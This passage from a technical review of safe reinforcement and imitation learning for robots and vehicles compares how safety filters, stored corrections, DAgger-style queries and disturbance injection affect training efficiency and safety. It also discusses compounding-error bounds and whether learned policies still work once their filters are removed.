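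Neither explanation accounts for the fixed ratio between the buffers, which can make the program use corrections more often than other records. A correction shows the outcome of an action the learner would not have chosen. Using these records often may help the value networks learn how to get past an obstacle, and so make staying at the bottom less attractive. No experiment tests this idea.

Three more training runs with the same filter could separate the causes:

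- Store the executed action, but keep all records in a single buffer. This removes the mismatch without using corrections more often.
- Keep two buffers and the fixed ratio, but store the proposed action in both. This uses corrected steps more often without removing the mismatch.
- Discard every corrected step. This removes the mismatch and the examples together.

Correct records would be enough if the first run learned as fast as Chen and Liu's method. If the third run matched that speed, the learner would not need the corrections as examples.

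### A quadrotor trained behind a filter

A filter can also reduce the interaction needed for training when the program never stores the filter's actions. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure of eight in five seconds. The policy controls the thrust of each rotor 50 times per second. At each step it earns exp(−2·e²) points, where e is the drone's distance in metres from its target position. A perfect flight earns 250 points, and one that is always half a metre off earns about 152.

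The task conflicts with the constraints. The drone has to stay in a space 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a policy that follows the path exactly breaks the limits at its outer edges. A predictive filter plans 20 steps ahead and changes the thrusts when necessary. The researchers study three changes to ordinary training:

1. Filter every action that the learner proposes.
2. Subtract α times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action from the reward.
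3. Start each episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

The researchers trained each combination five times using PPO and tested the policies from 100 safe starting states. Policies trained with filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times sooner than those from ordinary training, and passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions. With all three changes, the drone violated a constraint in only 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% in ordinary training. Some violations remained because the researchers let the filter exceed its limits slightly, with a penalty, so that it could always find a solution.

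The two savings differ because they measure different parts of training. The filtered policies' final return was about 214, and 80% of that is about 171. They reached 171 very early but took much longer to get from there to 200. The filter therefore helped most at the start, when an unaided learner still loses control of the drone. The 80% mark also depends on each method's own final return, so the saving at a fixed return of 200 is easier to compare with other studies.

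Ordinary training is also a weak baseline, because it learned faster when the researchers added a penalty for violating constraints. Compared with the fastest learner trained with this penalty, the best filtered learner reached 80% of its final return seven times sooner and needed 1.8 times fewer interactions to pass a return of 200.

Part of the saving comes from starting episodes in safe states. An episode that starts outside the safe set ends in a violation whatever the learner does, and provides little information about how to avoid violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that removing such starts markedly sped up learning. Their tests also began in safe states, which may have favoured learners trained from such states.

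The filter made each training step about five times slower in this simulator because it solves an optimisation problem at every step. Training to a return of 200 took about twice as long with the filter, despite needing 2.5 times fewer steps. Reaching the 80% mark took about half as long, since it needed ten times fewer steps. The filter's added time matters less when the rest of the system is slow. In a more detailed simulator, the filter raised the time per step only from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. On a real drone that receives 50 commands per second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds with or without the filter.

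The researchers also tested policies on a real Crazyflie, which had to fly a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. Out of a maximum return of 375, the policy from ordinary training scored 263.5, the one from ordinary training with a penalty for violations scored 311.7, and the best policy with all three changes scored 316.1. They had trained all the policies in simulation, so these flights show how well the policies transferred to a real drone, not how quickly a drone could learn in the air.

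The returns without the filter show how much some policies relied on it. In this table, β is the penalty for each step that violates a constraint, and "all changes" means filtering, a correction penalty and safe starts.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| All changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
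| All changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| All changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak correction penalty, the policies that flew best with the filter could hardly fly without it. A stronger penalty preserved the average return, but the results varied widely at α = 10. All the policies violated constraints without the filter. If the filter will be removed, the number of interactions a training method needs is therefore not enough reason to choose it.

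The correction penalty improved the drone's return but did not help Chen and Liu's vehicle. The drone earns a reward at every step for staying close to the path, so it would lose reward by waiting somewhere to avoid penalties.

These savings do not come from demonstrations, because PPO is an on-policy algorithm and the program stores the learner's own action, not the filter's. The records contain the mismatch that Chen and Liu blame for slow learning, yet the drone learned faster with the filter than without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an off-policy algorithm could treat the filter as an expert and store its actions instead, but they did not test this.

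### Changing only the stored record

Krasowski and colleagues ran the kind of comparison missing from the drone study. They kept the filter fixed and changed the learning tuple, testing five algorithms with ten random seeds each. In their harder task, a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The table shows average rewards after training for four combinations of algorithm and filter. All are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

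| Learning tuple | TD3, projection | TD3, random replacement | PPO, projection | PPO with discrete actions, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| Adaption penalty | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| Safe action | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.39 | −0.38 |

The first column most closely matches Chen and Liu's experiment because it combines TD3 with a filter that picks the nearest safe action. TD3 scored −0.90 without a filter. Adding the filter improved the score by 0.65, and storing the safe action instead of the proposed one added another 0.04. This second gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were 0.05 when the program stored the proposed action and 0.03 when it stored the safe one. In the easier task of balancing a pendulum, TD3 scored between −0.07 and −0.09 with these filters, whatever the program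 stored.

The results of Krasowski and colleagues probably differ from Chen and Liu's large gain because of the reward. The quadrotor's reward rises as it gets closer to its target, so the learner receives guidance at every step and does not have to discover a rare success. Corrections can then add little. Krasowski and colleagues also use a single buffer, without a fixed share of corrections in each batch. Their results suggest that correct records alone do not explain Chen and Liu's gain, but the tasks differ, so the comparison can't settle the question.

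Storing the safe action made PPO perform worse. With discrete actions and random replacement, the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter replaced 82% of the trained policy's actions instead of 2%. This fits Krasowski and colleagues' advice to use the safe action tuple only with off-policy algorithms.

Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty tuple did best with projection and with replacement. A small constant penalty was enough. These rewards measure the policies' performance at the end of training, not how many interactions the learners needed to reach a given level. Krasowski and colleagues report only that the filtered learners converged about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster.

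### Saving queries to an expensive controller

When a network learns only by imitation, the main burden may be the demonstrator's computing time. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, train a network to imitate a model predictive controller that swings a pendulum upright as fast as possible. The pendulum hangs from the end of an arm, which a motor moves back and forth in the horizontal plane. The controller respects limits on the arm's angle and acceleration, but takes 0.11 seconds on average to calculate one action and sometimes more than 0.7 seconds. This is too slow to control the pendulum and makes demonstrations slow to generate.

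The usual remedy for gaps in the demonstrations is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It lets the network control the system, queries the expert for the actions it would have taken in the states the network reached, and retrains the network on the enlarged data set. DAgger wastes queries on states that the network already handles well. De Baecke and colleagues therefore train the network to predict both the next action and the time left until the pendulum is upright. During a good run, the predicted time should fall by 0.03 seconds in every 0.03-second step. If it stalls, jumps or rises, the program queries the expert on states around that point, giving priority to errors early in the run.

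The program also improves the training data by discarding nearly identical records and giving less weight to a demonstration if similar starting states led to faster solutions. This weighting makes the network less likely to average two conflicting actions, but it does not help when both solutions are equally fast.

With these targeted queries, the network matched DAgger's performance with less than half the training data and in about a third of the training time. It also needed less data than a method that queries the expert wherever the network is uncertain. From 1,000 random starting states in simulation, the network and the expert each succeeded in about 96% of attempts. The network took a median of 1.62 seconds to bring the pendulum upright, compared with the expert's 1.35, but it computed each action in less than a millisecond on a graphics processor. It also swung up a real pendulum.

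Despite the savings, the program collected about 1.19 million data points and kept about 708,000 of them. Both counts are far larger than the 8,464 steps in Chen and Liu's experiment, but they are not directly comparable, because De Baecke and colleagues count states labelled by an expert in simulation, and their network never learns from a reward. Their baseline is another way of choosing demonstrations, so the result shows how to use an expert more efficiently, not whether imitation needs less interaction than reinforcement learning.

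Tagliabue and How (2024) also aim to learn from a model predictive controller with less data, but they use a robust controller. It plans a path and a "tube" around that path, and it can keep the system inside the tube despite disturbances. They use the tube to generate additional training examples. De Baecke and colleagues list this work as one of the few to test a network of this kind on real hardware.

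### How much of the saving is due to demonstrations

Of these studies, only Chen and Liu's measures how much less interaction a reinforcement learner needs when it learns from a safe controller's actions, and part of that saving comes from the filter. TD3 alone did not pass the threshold within 1,000 episodes. Adding the filter let it pass in 254, a reduction of roughly fourfold or more. Learning from the corrections as well reduced the number of episodes about tenfold further, to 26. At most, this tenfold reduction can be credited to demonstrations, and it includes the effect of the fixed ratio between the buffers.

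Training with the novelty bonus behind the same filter was just as fast without demonstrations, and unlike the two-buffer method it does not require an off-policy algorithm. However, the vehicle reached the goal more reliably over the first 50 episodes when it learned from the corrections. Chen and Liu did not combine the two methods, although they could be complementary, since the bonus encourages the vehicle to explore and it learns from the corrections how to avoid obstacles.

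For other tasks, the best predictor of savings is how informative the reward is. If success is rare and the algorithm is off-policy, storing corrections may save many interactions. If the reward gives feedback at every step, as it does for the hovering quadrotor, most of the benefit will probably come from the filter.

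## Why a copy of a safe controller is not itself safe

A proof that a safe controller keeps a system in the safe set covers only that controller's exact actions, not the nearly identical actions of a network that copies it. On the boundary of the safe set, a tiny difference can cause a crash. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s, 10 metres from a wall, stops in time only if it brakes at its full 5 m/s². A copy of the controller that brakes at 4.9 m/s² hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

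A cautious controller rarely lets the car get close to the boundary, so its runs seldom show how to recover from a mistake. A network trained on those runs therefore has few examples to follow when it makes a mistake.

### How a small mistake grows

Suppose the demonstrator lets the car coast until it must brake at 3 m/s² to stop at the wall. It then brakes at u = v²/(2d), the constant rate that would bring the car to a stop at the wall. A car travelling at 10 m/s starts braking 16.7 metres from the wall. If nothing disturbs the run, v² falls in proportion to d, so u stays at 3 until the car stops. Every demonstration therefore contains the same two actions, 0 before the braking point and 3 after it.

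A network can fit these records perfectly by learning to brake at 3 m/s². Suppose it starts braking 0.2 seconds late, when the car is 14.7 metres from the wall. The demonstrator would brake at 3.4 m/s² and stop in time, but the copy still brakes at 3. One second later, the car needs 4 m/s² to stop. After 1.5 seconds, it needs more than the brakes can deliver, and it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

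This growth of small mistakes is called compounding error. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a network will receive the same kind of data in use as in training. Imitation breaks this assumption because the copy's actions influence which states it reaches next, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Even a low error rate per step makes an error likely over a long run. If a copy has a 1% chance of error at each step, independently of the other steps, it makes at least one error in about 63% of 100-step runs (1 − 0.99^100). With a 0.1% chance, it still makes at least one in about 10% of them. A drone that receives 50 commands per second completes 100 steps in two seconds.

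The damage depends on what happens after the error. Suppose each correct step earns 1 point. If an error loses only that step's point, the copy loses 1 point out of 100 on average. If the copy never earns another point after its first error, it loses about 37 on average.

### The classic bounds

Two bounds describe how the loss grows with the number of steps T in an episode. Both assume a reward between 0 and 1 per step. Here ε is the average probability per step that the copy's action differs from the demonstrator's.

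| | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Loss grows with | εT² | μεT |
| Where ε is measured | In states the demonstrator visits | In states the learner visits |
| What the demonstrator supplies | Recorded runs | An action for each state the learner reaches |
| Cost of one wrong action | Anything up to the whole reward | At most μ, if the demonstrator acts from then on |

The cloning bound grows with T² because the first error can occur at any of T steps and can lose the copy up to T points. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows a loss of 100 points, which is everything the copy could earn, so it guarantees nothing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that the bound cannot be improved in general, even for systems with three states.

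DAgger, which has the demonstrator label the states the learner visits, has a loss bound that is linear in T if μ is a small constant. With μ = 1 and the same values of ε and T, the loss is about 1 point. But μ depends on the system. On the boundary of the safe set, one wrong action can make a crash unavoidable, even if the safe controller takes over immediately. In that case μ can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound also grows with T². The linear bound is useful only if the learner stays far enough inside the safe set that the controller can still prevent a crash after a wrong action.

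### When longer runs are no harder to copy

Foster, Block and Misra also show that cloning can do much better than the T² bound. They train the copy to give the highest possible probability to the demonstrator's recorded actions, and they count runs that contain an error rather than errors at each step. The copy and the demonstrator visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that a run contains any disagreement is the same whichever is in control. The expected loss is at most this probability times R, the largest possible reward for a run.

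For a demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrated runs and |Π| is the number of policies the copy could choose from. The length of a run matters only through R. If every step can earn a point, the loss grows linearly with T. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, it does not grow at all.

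Foster and colleagues show that enough demonstrated runs make errors rare across whole runs of any length. This does not conflict with the 63% figure, which assumes a 1% error rate at every step.

The result requires that the demonstrator be one of the policies the copy could learn, and the linear growth also depends on using one network for all time steps. Under these conditions, no method that queries the demonstrator during training can do better in every problem. If the network cannot represent the demonstrator exactly, a term that grows with T can return. In experiments, Foster and colleagues met this requirement by giving the copy the same network architecture as the demonstrator. Longer runs then did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. The loss did increase in a task of closing sequences of brackets, where longer sequences required a more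 complex demonstrator.

A learner may be unable to copy a safe controller exactly. The controller often solves an optimisation problem at each step, and a network of a given size may only approximate the solution. The learner may also lack information that the controller uses, as in Chen and Liu's work.

Querying the demonstrator can still help in some problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger quickly learns the correction, whereas cloning needs many runs because it has to learn the first action.

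### When continuous actions make errors grow exponentially

When actions are continuous, as in braking and steering, the copy's error can grow faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a learner that has only recorded runs and does not know how the system moves. The demonstrator and the copy are both smooth functions of the state. The systems are stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies out quickly, whether the demonstrator is in control or nobody is.

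Even in this apparently harmless setting, a copying error of size ε on the demonstrator's states can lead, over T steps, to a loss proportional to 1.05^T · ε, up to a fixed limit. Over 100 steps, the factor is about 130. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor can be 2^T, which exceeds 1,000 after ten steps. In that case, no method that learns only from the recorded runs avoids this growth, whatever kind of policy it produces.

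Simchowitz and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simplified system,

x_next = s · ρ · x + u,

where x is the deviation from the desired state, u is the control and ρ is a known number greater than 1. The sign s is either +1 or −1, and the learner does not know which. The demonstrator does know, and cancels any deviation immediately. Its runs therefore stay at x = 0 and contain no information about s.

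Suppose the copy responds to a deviation with u = k·x. Each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ if s is +1, and by k − ρ if s is −1. No value of k makes both factors smaller than 1 in absolute value. With ρ = 1.05, even the best choice, k = 0, lets a deviation of 0.01 grow to about 1.3 in 100 steps. This system is unstable without control, but the full proof uses pairs of stable systems. Applying no control would be safe in either system of a pair, but a smooth copy that matches the demonstrator on the recorded states will destabilise one of them.

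Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on one of these difficult systems. As training continued, the networks' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but they controlled the system less well. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Errors did not grow exponentially when a network predicted several actions at once and executed them without checking the state in between, because the system's stability had time to reduce the deviation.

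These findings are consistent with those of Foster and colleagues because the two groups measure copying error differently. Foster and colleagues' bound depends on the copy matching the demonstrator's actions exactly. This is possible when there are only a few actions, but when actions are continuous, a copy that brakes at 4.499 instead of 4.5 does not match. For a simple class of smooth functions, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the copy's average distance from the demonstrator shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1. Foster and colleagues' bound then allows the copy to lose the entire reward. Foster and colleagues' walking figure had continuous actions and showed no such exponential growth, but the exponential result describes the worst case, and many systems are easier.

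The engineers of a safe controller can avoid the worst case in two ways. First, they usually have a model of how the system moves, and a training program given this model can consider only copies that keep the model stable, though this may take a lot of computation. Second, they can make the demonstrations cover a wider range of states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator stabilises the system and the demonstrated states are spread out smoothly enough, for example by random noise.

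### Asking the safe controller about the learner's states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). With a safe controller as the demonstrator, it works like this:

1. Record some runs by the safe controller and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the system with a mixture of the two policies. At each step, the safe controller acts with probability β and the copy acts otherwise.
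3. For every state visited, ask the safe controller what it would have done and store its answer.
4. Retrain the copy on all the data collected so far.
5. Reduce β and return to step 2.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) states that the average of β over all rounds must approach zero, so that the copy eventually visits mostly states that result from its own actions. Keeping the old data matters because, as *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains, each new policy must succeed on every run seen so far, not just the latest ones.

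In the braking example, a copy that brakes late would reach 10 m/s at 14.7 metres, and the safe controller would label that state with a braking rate of 3.4 m/s². From several such labels, the network can learn that braking depends on speed and distance. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting policy as robust to drifting away from the expert's path.

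A program can query a safe controller thousands of times, which would exhaust a human expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used a human demonstrator for a kart-racing game and a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros. A pure safety filter can answer a query only if it receives a proposed action along with the state. Like DAgger's labels, Chen and Liu's corrections come from states the learner reaches, but their filter also executes the corrections, and their learner also trains on the reward.

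DAgger has to let the copy make mistakes in order to collect labels for them. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine a mistake may cause a crash before the controller's answer is of any use. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho proposed in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduces both this risk and the number of queries. It trains a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the copy's action will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a chosen threshold:

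1. If the safety policy predicts a small difference, let the copy act.
2. If it predicts a large difference, let the demonstrator act and add the state and its action to the training data.
3. Retrain the copy and the safety policy, and repeat.

Like EGPO's guardian, the safety policy measures how much the agent's action differs from its own, not how dangerous that action is. It may therefore fail to detect a small deviation at the boundary of the safe set, where braking at 4.9 instead of 5 is fatal. It is also a learned network, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

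DAgger also needs a demonstrator that acts sensibly in the states the copy reaches. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) gives an example from a simulated car race, where the demonstrator was a simple controller that steers towards the nearest point on a planned route. It drives well near the route but gives overly aggressive commands elsewhere. DAgger used these commands as labels and produced a worse driver than plain cloning did. A safe controller built from an accurate model does not have this weakness inside its safe set, though it may have other errors.

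### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

Another approach leaves the demonstrator in control but adds noise to each action before executing it, and stores the original action as the label. The noise moves the system off its usual path, so the demonstrations include the actions the demonstrator takes to get back.

In the braking example, suppose the program makes the car brake 1 m/s² less than the demonstrator commands. After one second, the demonstrator commands about 3.8 m/s² instead of 3, and the program records this stronger command. If the disturbance continued, the car would leave the safe set about 2.3 metres from the wall, and the demonstrator could no longer prevent a crash. The disturbance must therefore be strong enough that the demonstrator has to correct for it, but not so strong that the car can no longer stop in time.

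DART (2017), by Laskey and colleagues, measures how far the current copy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, then adds random noise of similar size to the demonstrator's actions while collecting more demonstrations. The new demonstrations therefore include corrections of errors like those the copy is likely to make. But random noise pushes the car away from the wall as often as towards it, so many of the extra records contain no dangerous situations.

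SAFE-GIL, by Ciftci and colleagues, chooses the direction deliberately. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to calculate which disturbance would bring the system closest to failure. Qiu and colleagues note that this requires the equations of motion and becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. Their own method, MPC-SafeGIL, replaces the calculation with simulated trials. At each step of a demonstration, it does the following:

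1. Choose a random disturbance strength between zero and a set maximum.
2. Simulate hundreds of control sequences from the current state, using only the part of the control range that the disturbance could not cancel.
3. Average the sequences that stay farthest from any obstacle, and take the first control of the result.
4. Disturb the demonstrator's action in the opposite direction, at the chosen strength.
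5. Execute the disturbed action, but store the demonstrator's original one.

The program thus works out the safest direction and pushes the other way. Qiu and colleagues compared the result with the exact calculation for a simple car model at 100,000 random states and found a mean squared error of 0.19, which they consider low. But if both methods always use the full disturbance of 0.5 radians per second, this error means they push in opposite directions in about 19% of those states.

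They then tested the method on three robots, with all demonstrations collected in simulation.

| | Four-legged robot | Race car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Walk past four obstacles to a goal | Drive two laps without touching the edge | Fly 4 metres past obstacles |
| Demonstrator | Predictive planner | Route-following controller | Predictive controller |
| Largest disturbance, as a share of the strongest control | 70% | 20% | 50% |
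| Simulated sequences per step | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| How far ahead each sequence looks | 4 s | 1 s | 2 s |

The networks received much less information than the demonstrators. The quadrotor's network, for instance, had eight distance readings and the drone's horizontal velocity, while its demonstrator had the exact position of every obstacle.

For the four-legged robot, Gaussian and uniform random noise did not improve on cloning. DART helped somewhat, and MPC-SafeGIL had the fewest collisions and the most successful runs, though it still collided in roughly a quarter of attempts with 80 demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues report that collision rates fell from 37% to 34% to 19% as the maximum disturbance strength rose from 30% to 50% to 70%. They warn that beyond some strength, the robot would enter states from which the demonstrator could not recover.

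In the car race, every kind of noise improved on plain cloning, and MPC-SafeGIL again did best. On a track not used in training, its car drove an average of 68 metres before a collision or the end of the lap, compared with 49 metres after training with Gaussian noise, 43 with uniform noise and 26 with plain cloning. Adding a predictive safety filter at test time reduced collisions for both the clone and the MPC-SafeGIL network. But the clone with the filter collided more often than the MPC-SafeGIL network without it, because the clone sometimes drove towards the edge too fast for the filter to prevent a collision.

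The quadrotor flew safely in 73% of simulated attempts after training with MPC-SafeGIL and in 41% after cloning. A real Crazyflie drone flew safely in 9 out of 12 flights with MPC-SafeGIL and 3 out of 12 with cloning. The clone backed away from an obstacle correctly, but then kept flying backwards even when a gap opened in front of it. Its demonstrations contained few states with a large backward velocity, since an undisturbed demonstrator seldom needed to retreat. The disturbed demonstrator retreated more often, so its demonstrations also showed how to resume the flight.

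These results show that recoveries are worth demonstrating, but a drone that completes 9 of 12 flights is far from guaranteed to be safe. The demonstrators also had no proven safe set. If they had, the program could reduce the disturbance as the system approached the set's boundary, so that the system could recover in every demonstration if the model is correct.

### Moving the copy's actions towards the safe set

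The methods above choose better training states but still train the network only to match the demonstrator. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, also use the safety filter to correct the network during training. After training, the network runs without the filter. Their method repeats two kinds of update:

1. Move the network's actions towards the demonstrator's.
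2. Ask the filter for the safe action nearest to each of the network's own actions, and move the network towards it. Do this several times, with new answers from the filter each time.

The number of safety updates after each imitation update rises slowly during training, from one to eight. This method differs from cloning a filtered demonstrator because the filter corrects the network's own errors. It also differs from adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss, where a single update has to balance imitation and safety.

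Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated race car, collecting data with DAgger. The demonstrator was a predictive controller that drives fast but often breaks the limits. The filter accepted an action only if a backup controller could then brake and steer to the centre of the track while staying within slightly narrowed limits for 15 steps. An episode counted as a violation if the car moved more than 0.55 metres from the centreline or turned more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track.

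| Controller | Violating episodes | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Demonstrator with filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Copy of the demonstrator | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copy of the filtered demonstrator | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Copy with a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Copy with alternating updates | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The filtered demonstrator never violated a limit in these tests, but its copy did in 6.7% of episodes. This is the clearest measurement here of how much safety can be lost through copying alone. Alternating updates reduced violations to 7 in 720 episodes without making the car slower than the ordinary copy. Five of the seven came from one of the six training runs, so the result varies somewhat from run to run.

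Querying the filter again before every safety update reduced violations. When the filter's outputs stayed fixed during each block of safety updates, 6.1% of episodes violated the limits. With new outputs before every update and the number of updates held constant at seven, 2.5% did, so gradually increasing that number mattered less than getting new outputs. The repeated queries require more computation during training.

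Cao and Borrelli also prove that the network's actions at all the training states approach the sets of safe actions as the number of safety updates per round grows. The proof assumes that the training states are fixed, the safe actions in each state form a convex set, the filter finds the nearest safe action exactly, and each safety update moves the network's actions consistently towards the safe ones. Under a somewhat stronger condition, they also bound how far the actions end up from the best safe imitation of the demonstrator.

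The race does not meet these conditions. The certified actions do not form a convex set, and the filter only approximates the nearest certified action by checking 57 candidates. It intervenes in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for safety updates. Because the network uses the same weights for every state, correcting its actions in those states changes its actions in other states too. Between 88% and 95% of the total squared change fell on states that needed no correction. In a simpler test where only 1.5% of states needed correction, further safety updates stopped bringing the network closer to the best safe policy.

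The improvement in the race seems to come from the data. Cao and Borrelli trained a new network by imitation alone on the final data set from a run with alternating updates. This network violated the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for one trained on the data from ordinary imitation. The safety updates had changed how the car drove during training, which changed the states the demonstrator labelled. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat this test with data from the penalty method.

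Even when its conditions hold, the convergence result covers only the training states. The copy could still brake too late between or beyond those states and reach ones unlike any it was trained on. The car can stay safe indefinitely only if it starts in the safe set, the model is correct, and the network chooses a safe action in every state the car visits. Cao and Borrelli therefore recommend a run-time filter as a fallback.

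## Whether the safe controller can be removed after training

When a reinforcement learner trains with a safety filter, its training results reflect the combined performance of the learner and the filter. Some learners hardly need the filter by the end of training, while others fail immediately without it. Researchers disagree about whether to prevent this dependence or keep the filter permanently.

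### How a learner comes to depend on its filter

Filter dependence means that a learner performs well only while the safety filter is correcting it. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and moving at 10 m/s, and the learner proposes to brake at 1 m/s² when stopping in time requires 5 m/s². The filter brakes at 5 m/s² instead, so the learner is not penalized for its bad proposal. With the filter off, the car would hit the wall at almost 9 m/s.

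Unsafe proposals may even be easier to learn than safe ones. Driving towards the goal at full speed is a simpler rule than one that also covers when and how hard to brake, and it may get just as much reward while the filter is correcting it. In states where the filter always intervenes, the network's output then depends mainly on what it learned for neighbouring states, where it was right to keep driving.

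Storing the filter's action as a demonstration gives the learner the missing information, but the learner may still overestimate the value of actions that the filter never lets it execute. Once the filter is switched off, the learner can also enter states outside the safe set, which it never visited in training.

The obvious test is to run the same policy with and without its filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this with their simulated quadrotor, and one policy's return fell from 214 to 31 when the filter was removed. Chen and Liu did not report such a test, so evidence on removal has to come from other work.

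### 880 agents with and without their filters

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) report the largest comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested every final policy in 100 episodes with a filter and 100 without.

In the easier task, the agent must keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright for 200 steps. In the harder one, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so a craft can obey the limit and still arrive too fast to dock.

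The researchers compared five ways of training:

1. Use no filter.
2. Use no filter, but subtract a penalty for each violation.
3. Use a filter and store the proposed action.
4. Do the same, but subtract a penalty for each correction.
5. Use a filter and store the action it executed.

The experiments used PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), an off-policy algorithm. They also used four filters for the docking task. Two use action replacement with a backup controller, and two use projection. In each pair, one filter uses a formula for the safe set, and the other simulates what the backup controller would do.

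The table shows how often the PPO agents docked in the two-dimensional version of the task. The first figure in each pair is with the filter and the second without it.

| Training | Replacement, formula | Replacement, simulation | Projection, formula | Projection, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% / 47% | 73% / 27% | 61% / 37% | 49% / 20% |
| No filter, violation penalty | 67% / 68% | 91% / 93% | 68% / 69% | 78% / 76% |
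| Filter, proposed action stored | 85% / 83% | 92% / 34% | 96% / 23% | 96% / 19% |
| Filter, correction penalty | 88% / 89% | 73% / 46% | 93% / 80% | 95% / 77% |
| Filter, executed action stored | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Agents trained without a filter or a violation penalty often failed to dock, and when tested without a filter they broke the speed limit in more than 120 steps per episode. Agents trained with the penalty but no filter broke it in about one step per episode and did equally well when tested with and without a filter. Because they had trained without a filter, they could not have learned to rely on one.

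The agents that trained behind a filter without a penalty became clearly dependent on three of the four filters. Agents trained with the fourth filter, in the first column, still docked in 83% of tests without it, but they broke the speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps. That filter seems not to have fully enforced the limit during use, because the agents' average return was about −22 even with the filter on, and only speeding could lower the return that much under this reward.

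The correction penalty helped, but not reliably. With the first filter, the agents docked in 89% of tests after the filter was removed and broke the limit about once per episode. With the other three, they still broke it about 150 times. One likely reason is that the penalty was only 0.001 points per correction, so a craft that needed 200 corrections lost 0.2 points but earned 1 point for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later work. In three dimensions, for three of the four filters, agents trained with the same penalty docked in 89% to 93% of unfiltered tests.

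Chance also had a large effect on the results. In the first two rows, the agents trained without any filter, so the second figures in each row should differ only by chance. They range from 20% to 47% in the first row and from 68% to 93% in the second. This variation makes the filters hard to rank, although Hamilton and colleagues favour replacement with a formula. Chance does not explain a drop from 96% to 19%, because both figures come from the same agents.

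A filter can also hinder a policy that does not need it. In the three-dimensional task, agents trained with the violation penalty docked in 80% of tests without a filter but in only 3% with the projection filter that uses simulation. That filter changed their action at every step.

### What storing the executed action achieved

The fifth set-up is the closest to learning from demonstrations, but it failed with PPO. The agents almost never docked. On the pendulum, they lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. This is consistent with Krasowski and colleagues' advice against storing executed actions for on-policy algorithms.

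The same set-up worked on the pendulum with SAC. The next table gives totals over 1,000 test episodes. An episode ends early if the pendulum leaves the allowed range.

| SAC training | Corrections with the filter on | Episodes that ended early with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 294 | 0 |
| Filter, proposed action stored | 37 | 1 |
| Filter, executed action stored | 3 | 0 |
| Filter, correction penalty | 0 | 0 |

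(The figure of one episode ending early is inferred from the reported mean and spread of episode lengths.) Storing the executed action left the learner almost independent of its filter. But the task was easy enough for SAC to learn without any filter, so this result shows little more than that the stored corrections did no harm. The docking task would have been a better test, but SAC rarely docked under any set-up. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind.

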